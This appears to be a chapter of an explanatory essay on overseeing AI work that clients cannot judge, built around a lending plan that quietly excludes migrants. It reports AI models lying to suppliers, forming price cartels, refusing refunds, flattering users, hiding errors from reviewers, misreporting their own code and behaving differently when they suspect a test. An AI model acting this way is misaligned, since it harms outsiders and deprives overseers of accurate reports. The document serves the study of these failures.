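John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, believes that a client's ignorance is the main obstacle to delegating work the client could not do. He begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

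Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client in it has managed to hire a real expert. Someone who knows nothing about a field can't reliably tell experts from confident fools or from people who hide problems. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that a company without taste can't make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because it won't recognise one. Training has the same problem, because people who can't tell expert writing from an imitation can't reliably reward the expert version.

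Clients may also misunderstand good advice without realizing it. Worst of all, they may never notice that the work has failed, and then they can't learn from it and try again. The lender's manager is this sort of client. She asked for higher profits, got them, and has no reason to ask for anything different next time.

His remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject, and he expects even incomplete knowledge to help. The manager wouldn't need to be a statistician to ask for acceptance rates by group, but she would need to have heard of indirect exclusion.

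A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can gain something from an expert's work without matching the expert's ability. Otherwise, someone who solved a hard problem could never convince anyone else of the solution. The reviewer still wanted clients to move slowly and guard against deception.

Another reply is that non-experts can commission work they don't understand if they can verify the result. President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but he could see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Louis XV of France had the money to reward anyone who could protect him from smallpox, but he had no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. On this view, a client should divide a project into parts with results that anyone can check.

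This works for the part of the plan that the lender specified. The manager can check profit, and the system delivered it. She could also have asked for a plan that keeps the selection ratio above 0.8, and an auditor could have checked that too. But she would have had to know beforehand that the ratio mattered, so Wentworth's objection applies again when the client decides what to ask for.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says his disagreement with Paul Christiano goes well beyond AI. He believes Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth tests this idea against things he has bought for his home, such as his keyboard and refrigerator. A keyboard can type well and still cause problems that its owner never connects with it, such as sore wrists years later.

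Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, adds bad motives to the client's problem in an analogy that Holden Karnofsky quotes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can set a work trial or an interview but can't see résumés or ask for references. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help. Others are "sycophants" who want to please the child now, even if this does harm later, or "schemers" who want the money and power for themselves. All three groups have reason to behave well in the trial.

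The analogy exaggerates the weakness of today's managers, who are adults and can consult lawyers, other firms and their own records. It also focuses on choosing the right adviser, but even with a saint, the child would have to know enough about the company to say what should happen to its customers. The lender's system pleased the manager and left out what she hadn't asked about, so it resembles a saint with narrow instructions, or perhaps a sycophant, and she couldn't tell which from the plan alone.

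### Do better systems make fewer mistakes?

A more capable system may need less checking, because it should make fewer forecasting errors and may detect side effects that a weaker system would miss. Leike pointed out in 2022 that language models already contain a great deal of knowledge about human preferences and values. A system with information about why lenders get into trouble over residence rules could warn the manager without being asked.

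An AI system's abilities may improve unevenly. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current systems seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. This is modest evidence, since it is one author's impression from using the systems. Leike also reported in January 2026 that his colleagues had worked on hard tasks without clear criteria for much of 2025 but made little progress, and he wasn't sure why.

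Fewer mistakes would protect the lender from bankruptcy more than they would protect its applicants, because the residence rule is not a mistake about profit. A system that predicts profit more accurately may find more such rules, and whether it mentions the people they exclude depends on what it treats as relevant to the request.

Systems also don't automatically explain themselves better as they improve. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment with school mathematics problems. The researchers trained one model to solve problems correctly and convince a small checking model. They trained another to convince the checker of wrong solutions, while the checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became faster and more accurate as this training went on. When the researchers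 instead trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

Developers can train a model to write solutions that people find easier to check, at least for school mathematics, but the model in the experiment solved fewer problems than it could have if trained only for correctness. The researchers also relied on known answers to decide which solutions were right, and they would have no such answers for a lending strategy.

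### Does bad work usually show?

Some people think work that is hard to check is the exception. If a company hires a bad head of marketing, it eventually notices that it has no new customers. If an AI programmer deletes the tests instead of fixing the program, users find that the program doesn't work. On this view, most firms can wait for problems to appear and then replace whoever did the work, and bridges are unusual because a bad design may fail only years later, with terrible results.

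In one thought experiment, someone gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to reward it if the account grows to $1 billion. They wait a year before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other misconduct. The reward depends on the account balance and the investigation, so they never have to judge a business plan. The person who proposed this did not mean it to show that waiting is safe, and expects that such a method could be very profitable right up until a powerful system takes control.

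The argument is convincing for ordinary incompetence. If a plan loses money, the loss will show up in the accounts, and a manager who couldn't judge the plan in advance will still learn something. But the lender's plan makes money. A year of investigation might well find nothing unlawful, since the rule on residence is close to a practice that US regulators allow. Refused applicants might complain, but each sees only one refusal and may never learn which rule caused it. Judged by profit, the plan has succeeded, and the lender has a reason to use it again.

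### Is the problem too little time?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thinks researchers focus too much on plans and actions that no human could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central difficulty is reviewing many actions that people could each understand given enough time. Developers have to budget human time for each action, and that budget will be far smaller than the whole project's. Better oversight methods would let people judge actions equally well in less time.

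He expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. A developer could probably detect a dangerous action by such a system if it spent its entire budget on checking that action, but it couldn't do this for every action. He also distinguishes how many reviews an organisation can afford from how soon each one is ready. A late verdict can delay an AI system or make its training less effective.

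This objection fits the lender's plan better than the others do. A person can understand all three rules. An analyst with applicant records and a few days could discover the ratio of 0.58, but a manager with six minutes almost certainly would not. If the lender reviewed fewer plans and spent more time on each, it would catch more of these cases.

But the analyst would have to spend some of those days on the right question, and a longer review doesn't guarantee that. Even a month of work wouldn't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. Shlegeris offers an argument but doesn't measure how quickly judgement improves with time, and he calls for research on this.

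### Should anyone build an AI chief executive?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks nobody should be trying to build an "AI CEO", an example people often use to explain why they need scalable oversight. He would rather have developers make systems reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help. He also considers it circular to use AI assistants to establish that another system is safe, because someone first has to establish that the assistants are safe. He would still accept assistants as an extra filter, with developers releasing a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI assistance.

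Critics reply that building systems that can run a company is dangerous, whatever job people give them. If developers keep making more capable models and merely agree not to use them for complex work, anyone who breaks the agreement could cause a disaster. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Krueger agrees that limits on model size matter too, and thinks that a world worried enough to limit either size or use would probably limit both.

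His proposal would keep AI systems away from the 150-page strategy, which the manager knows she isn't equipped to judge. It would do less about the original plan, which has three simple rules that she felt perfectly able to judge.

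## What happens when a system is trained on judgements people cannot make well?

A manager who wrongly approves the lender's plan makes one mistake. If developers train a system on verdicts like hers, the system will write more plans like that one. Training rewards any plan that reviewers rate highly, whether the plan is good or the reviewers overrate it.

### Choosing the best of 100 plans

A simple model shows how much of a high rating reflects a plan's true value. An AI system writes 100 plans, a reviewer rates them, and the firm adopts the one with the highest rating. Each plan has a true value, V, which includes its effects on people who never see it. The rating is V + E, where E is the reviewer's error. V and E each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. They are independent, so the reviewer is as likely to overrate a bad plan as a good one.

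If V and E each have a standard deviation of 1, the ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected rating is 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. V accounts for half of the variance in the ratings, so half of the winner's expected rating, or 1.77, comes from V and the other half comes from error.

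If plans become harder to judge and the spread of the errors doubles to 2, the ratings have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the winner's expected rating rises to 2.508 × √5 = 5.61. But V accounts for only a fifth of that variance, so the winner's expected true value falls to 1.12.

| Spread of errors | Winner's expected rating | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
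| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 10.34 | 0.61 | 9.73 |

A firm that looked only at the ratings would think its plans were improving as its reviewer got worse. The firm adopts only the top-rated plan, and a plan is more likely to come top if the reviewer has overrated it. This happens even though her errors average zero across all plans.

In this model, the chosen plan is still better than average even when the errors have a spread of 2. Choosing from 1,000 plans instead of 100 raises its expected true value from 1.12 to 1.45, but also raises the expected error from 4.49 to 5.80.

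### Errors that depend on the plan

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic for lending plans. The three rules raise profit by refusing people, and the reviewer sees the profit but not the people refused. The more a plan relies on such rules, the lower its true value may be and the more she overrates it, which makes V and E negatively correlated.

If V has a spread of 1, E has a spread of s, and the correlation between them is ρ, the winner's expected true value is

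2.508 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs).

With s = 2 and ρ = −0.5, the winning plan's expected true value is zero, so the firm would do equally well by picking a plan at random, although the winner's expected rating is still 4.34. With ρ = −0.8, the expected true value is −1.12, so the firm would do better to pick at random.

Some errors are harmless or even useful. If the reviewer overrates every plan by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. If she tends to overrate good plans, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between her error and a plan's true value, the winner's expected true value rises to 1.90. It is hard to tell which case applies to real business plans, because measuring the correlation requires knowing their true value.

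### Why training repeats the selection

RLHF repeats a milder version of this choice thousands of times, each time making high-scoring answers more likely. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this effect, but it also limits real improvement.

The labelling errors that affect a trained system are mostly those it can exploit. If a tired labeller clicks the wrong button, the mistake has nothing to do with the plan's content, and such mistakes mostly cancel out over many ratings. But if labellers regularly overrate confident forecasts, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the language model learns to write confidently.

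A system can learn to mislead its evaluators without intending to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a human evaluator believed a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. The evaluator's approval rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about AI risk, explains how accidents like this can turn into skilled deception. Some outputs misrepresent something by chance. Reviewers penalise the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so later outputs contain more of the kind they miss. Suppose some lending plans mention that the residence rule will exclude many migrants, and others recommend the same rule without saying so. If reviewers reject only the plans that mention the exclusion, they teach the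 system not to mention it.

The two people disagree about how accurate a reward model needs to be. One asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be disastrous. The other replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, and that the danger lies in regions where ratings are far from what people want. The first answers that a measure can also fail in ordinary situations. At 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day and drifted towards lighter books. Lending plans could go wrong in either way, since profit is an imperfect measure of ordinary plans and a very poor measure of plans that make money by excluding people.

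### An experiment and its failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. The paper used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program that counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average).

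The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots, and the other used a task-specific reward model based on ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

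They then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
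|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One faulty program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but every test its reviewers wrote. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

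Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the earlier paper's findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were never given the passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded right.

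They repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the general reward. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they used the newer model without the previously missing text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They lacked the computing power to test the task-specific reward, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

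Wen and colleagues said that the missing information was part of the design, because real reviewers also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper never mentioned this and that developers would treat the missing information as a serious bug. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Given the critique, the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does when the facts are available. But when a labeller rates a lending strategy, the facts may be missing even without a bug. Neither the plan's text nor the labeller's instructions contain the applicants' records, so a reward model trained on the labeller's ratings can't learn who would be refused. The replication suggests that a system trained on such ratings won't learn to be right, but it is weaker evidence on whether the system would learn to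 mislead.

### What the reviewer never sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the AI system sees everything that happens, but the reviewer sees only part of it. The reviewer forms a belief about the rest and rates the result by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the reviewer saw everything, so it trains the system towards whatever looks best given what she can see.

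In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the reviewer reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean that it hid a failed installation or that it never tried to install anything. If the reviewer thinks hiding is unlikely enough, she prefers an empty log to a visible error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

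Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate a basic result from this work. If plan A is truly best but plan B gets the highest rating, then

(error in B's rating) − (error in A's rating) ≥ (true value of A) − (true value of B).

Suppose plan A earns the lender 100 and costs the refused applicants 10, so it is worth 90. Plan B earns 114 and costs them 60, so it is worth 54. The reviewer sees only the lender's accounts and assumes that refusals cost 10 under either plan, so she rates A at 90 and B at 104. She rates A correctly but overrates B by 50, which is more than the 36 by which A is better, so she ranks the worse plan higher.

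For B to gain on A in this way, B must be overrated more than A or underrated less. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a system increases overestimation and looks better as a result, and *overjustification* when it reduces underestimation but delivers less true value. Their theorem states that if what the reviewer sees is fully determined by what happened, a system that is best by her ratings but not truly best must do at least one of the two. The lender's plan B is deceptive inflation, although the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

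Overjustification means spending so much on showing that work is good that the work itself suffers, as when a doctoral student spends a weekly meeting describing past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A reviewer of lending plans could cause it by assuming that any plan without evidence of fairness hurts people. The system might then recommend an expensive report on every loan refusal, even if the money would do more good as loans.

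The theorem applies to a system that has reached the highest possible rating, which real training may never do. It also assumes that reviewers rate consistently according to their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Lang and colleagues show that modelling what the reviewer believes can sometimes correct for errors in her ratings, but that some ambiguity may remain however many ratings people give. Suppose the lender's accounts look the same whether the refused applicants find loans elsewhere or fall into debt with expensive lenders. The reviewer's ratings then reveal only her average view of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and not how much worse she considers the second.

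In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the reviewer's beliefs into account found it in three, but in the fourth the ratings did not contain enough information to identify it. This version used the reviewer's exact beliefs, which nobody knows for a real lending manager.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

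The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. As with the lender's three rules, testing the changes separately did not show their combined effect.

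Approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

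This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. It is still good evidence that a well-equipped developer can mistake approval for quality in a widely used product. OpenAI found the problem within days because it affected the people using the model. When a lender follows an AI-written plan, the applicants it refuses don't use the system that wrote the plan, so they can't rate its answers.

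Sycophancy also makes "Are you sure?" a less reliable check on a plan, because a model may respond by replacing a sound plan with a worse one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question led models to change their answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although it contains no new information. The paper suggests that RLHF taught the models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but its researchers could not look inside the models to confirm this.

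### When measurable goals crowd out others

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) applies a similar argument to society. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help worked. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

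Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage, and Christiano expects machine learning to increase that advantage by searching through far more strategies than people could try. At first, profit reflects the value that companies give their customers. As the search becomes more powerful, he expects more of the profit to come from manipulating customers, influencing regulators and theft.

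Christiano thinks people will hold this back for a while by noticing problems and improving the measures. For example, the lender could require a selection ratio of at least 0.8. Under its three rules, it accepts 1,266 of the 3,000 applicants in group B, a ratio of 0.58. But if the plan also closes some branches, and 830 of the people it would have refused never apply, the lender accepts 1,266 out of 2,170. The ratio rises to 0.80 without any extra loans. Someone could then count the people who never apply, but each new measure leaves something else out. He fears that correcting the measures will eventually become too complex for people and pass to systems that also pursue measurable goals.

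*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that Christiano's argument requires the gap between how well easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals are pursued to be much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Companies pursued profit at the expense of strangers long before AI, and laws and public pressure limited some of the damage. Christiano's essay explains how the gap could widen but doesn't measure it, so it is better evidence of a risk than of how soon the risk will become serious.

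### What better feedback can repair

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues, separates problems that developers could fix within RLHF from fundamental ones that call for a different approach. It classes mistakes from haste or inattention as fixable, and people's inability to judge difficult tasks well as fundamental.

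Averaging several ratings helps with careless mistakes. In the model of 100 plans, suppose each reviewer's errors are independent of value and have a spread of 2. If four reviewers' errors are also independent of one another, averaging their ratings halves the spread and raises the winner's expected true value from 1.12 to 1.77. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from mistakes they all share, averaging can't raise that value above 1.45, however many reviewers there are.

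Better information, such as the applicants' records, can correct shared mistakes. Since full records are expensive to collect and check, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a smaller number based on full information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing people simulated consequences before they give their ratings. To find out which refused applicants would have repaid, the lender would still have to lend to some of them or learn what happened to them elsewhere.

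Training reviewers helps when they could answer a question but don't think to ask it. The lender could teach them to compare acceptance rates by group and to look for proxies. But training has limits when the task is hard and time is short. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment practised on warm-up examples and earned more for correct verdicts, but still approved many wrong answers.

Developers can use written principles to make their expectations explicit. A developer could require every lending plan to state whom it would exclude, and reviewers could reject any plan that didn't. This would remove the reward for omitting that information, provided reviewers could tell when the statement was false or incomplete. OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but none of its release tests measured it. The company has since said it will add tests for sycophancy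 and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

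## Do current AI systems recommend harmful business strategies?

In business simulations during 2026, several leading AI models lied to suppliers, fixed prices with rivals and refused customers their refunds. They were trying to make money, which is also what the lender asked for. But lying and price-fixing are easier to recognise than the lender's residence rule, and a model that avoids both might still recommend the rule.

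### Three routes to the same plan

A system could arrive at the lender's plan by pursuing only the stated goal of profit. It could also recommend the rule because lenders in its data have often used similar ones, whether or not the rule suits this lender. Or it could identify whom the rule excludes and leave that out because the manager might object.

The plan could read the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and see how the system responds.

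| Change | If it pursues only profit | If it repeats patterns | If it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager also asks for fair access to loans | It drops or softens the rule | It may keep the rule | It may keep the rule and call it fair |
| New records show that length of residence doesn't predict repayment | It drops the rule | It keeps the rule | It probably drops the rule |
| The manager asks who will be refused | It answers as well as it can | It answers as well as it can | It gives a false or incomplete answer |
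| The manager says she won't object to exclusion | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | It mentions the exclusion |

The routes can overlap. For example, a system might learn the rule from old lending manuals, keep it because it is profitable, and omit its drawbacks. A wrong answer about who will be refused a loan is weak evidence of concealment unless the researcher can show that the system had worked out the right answer.

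### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests how well AI models run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may cheat it or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", which is similar to the lender's request. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

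Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ended the solo year with about $8,000 on average. In the Arena it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Claude Opus 5 followed in July and earned more. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the Arena it broke 11 truces with rivals and paid only $8.54 in refunds. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

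Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models. The balances below are averages from solo runs, and the findings on cartels come from the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
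| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

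These models deceived suppliers on behalf of the company that owned the machine. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, which the owner could have read, that its policy was to keep suppliers from learning about duplicate shipments. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model may deceive outsiders for its user's benefit, but much weaker evidence that it would deceive the user. In the lender's case, the manager is the user and the refused applicants are the outsiders.

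Misconduct also did not reliably raise earnings. Astra earned the most and never lied. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, returned to deceptive bargaining but earned less than the older Opus 4.7. A developer may therefore be able to build a model that is both honest and profitable, at least for running vending machines.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

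The simulation differs from the lender's case in two further ways. Nobody reviews the model's emails before it sends them, whereas a manager who read a plan to quote false prices could check those prices against the invoices. A vending machine also sells to anyone who pays, so the model has little opportunity to exclude a group of customers.

### What the models refused to do

In the same simulations, models also refused harmful strategies many times. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices in the five Arena runs with Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Fable 5 colluded and lied but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

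The models refused to collude for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 seemed to decline mostly because it feared a penalty. In one case it considered whether another agent would report it for collusion, found no rule against coordinating prices, and agreed to a deal that raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. A model that behaves well because it fears a penalty will probably behave worse when it expects nobody to notice.

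Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does. If so, such a model would permit the residence rule, because the rule's harm is hard to detect.

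Even a model with firmer principles might not object to the residence rule. It can refuse price-fixing just by recognising a well-known offence, but here it would have to work out who lives at new addresses before it could object. The lender needs a model that does this without being asked and then tells the manager. Refusing to join a cartel is poor evidence that a model has that ability.

### Models that suspect a test

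A model that knows it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". People disagree about how much the simulation excuses such behavior. Some think an honest model would not lie even in a game. Others think it might, just as an honest person can bluff in the board game Diplomacy, if it can tell games from reality. That may be hard with business plans, because a request for a lending strategy is a few paragraphs of text and may look much the same whether it comes from a bank or a researcher.

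Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave better than it would in real use. In an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

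peralice also found Fable 5.2 claiming that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, in ways that hid what the code did. This is closer to the concealment that would matter to the lender than anything in the vending tests, because the model was misreporting its own work to the person checking it.

Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the model remembered the paper describing the test, assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and treated customers' complaints as test questions. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. The model also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. A result like this is hard to interpret as a measure of skill or honesty.

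Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The business magazine Inc., writing about the Opus 4.6 card, describes the model's Vending-Bench score as a record and a major advance in running a business. Conduct became harder to ignore in July, when Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The Japanese site TechFeed recounts that a press report on Opus 5's cartels appeared to contradict this five days later. The two claims could both be true, because a model may rarely deceive across a wide range of tests and still do so often when its only instruction is to make money.

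The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, measures suspicion more directly. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this affected a choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion improves or worsens the model's behaviour.

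Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, relying partly on outside testers and on transcripts of the model's use inside the company. These transcripts are probably better evidence than a simulation, though a model may also suspect a test during ordinary use.

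### Tuning models to win customers and votes

The vending models received a profit goal in their instructions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead studied models tuned to win over an audience in simulated sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts. In all three settings, the tuned models became more successful but also more deceptive or harmful.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
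|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful and keep to the facts. The result fits the previous section's account of training on approval, except that here the approval comes from customers and voters instead of labellers.

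The percentages are relative increases, so a rise of 188.6 per cent, or nearly three times as much disinformation, could be a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers may catch more lies or fewer, and they can return a product and tell their friends.

A firm that tuned a model on its own sales figures would be repeating this experiment on real people. For the lender, though, profit per client would be a more worrying measure than sales. A misleading advert has to persuade the person it harms, who may later complain, whereas a lending rule can raise profit per client even if the refused applicants never read anything the model wrote.

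### Audits of hiring and lending

Researchers were looking for discrimination in automated decisions before language models were common. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool, reported in 2018, that learned to repeat patterns in its data, penalising CVs that contained the word "women's".

The usual audit of a language model is based on field experiments on employers. Researchers prepare two CVs that are identical except for the name, one common among white Americans and the other among Black Americans, and see whether the decision changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to current ones, using 24,024 pairs of CVs for each model. They also tested 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs for each.

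The racial bias reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour women's names too. The researchers find the reversal consistent with changes between 2023 and 2024 in how developers trained models after their initial training on text. If those changes caused it, current models don't simply reproduce the hiring patterns in their data, because later training can reverse them. This is still a bias, though, and an applicant with a white-sounding name could now lose out.

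Other audits disagree. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) summarises several, including a large experiment in which models scored candidates with women's names higher and those with Black men's names lower when qualifications were comparable. In India, some researchers found that models more often shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names. Others changed the caste, gender and region suggested by names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

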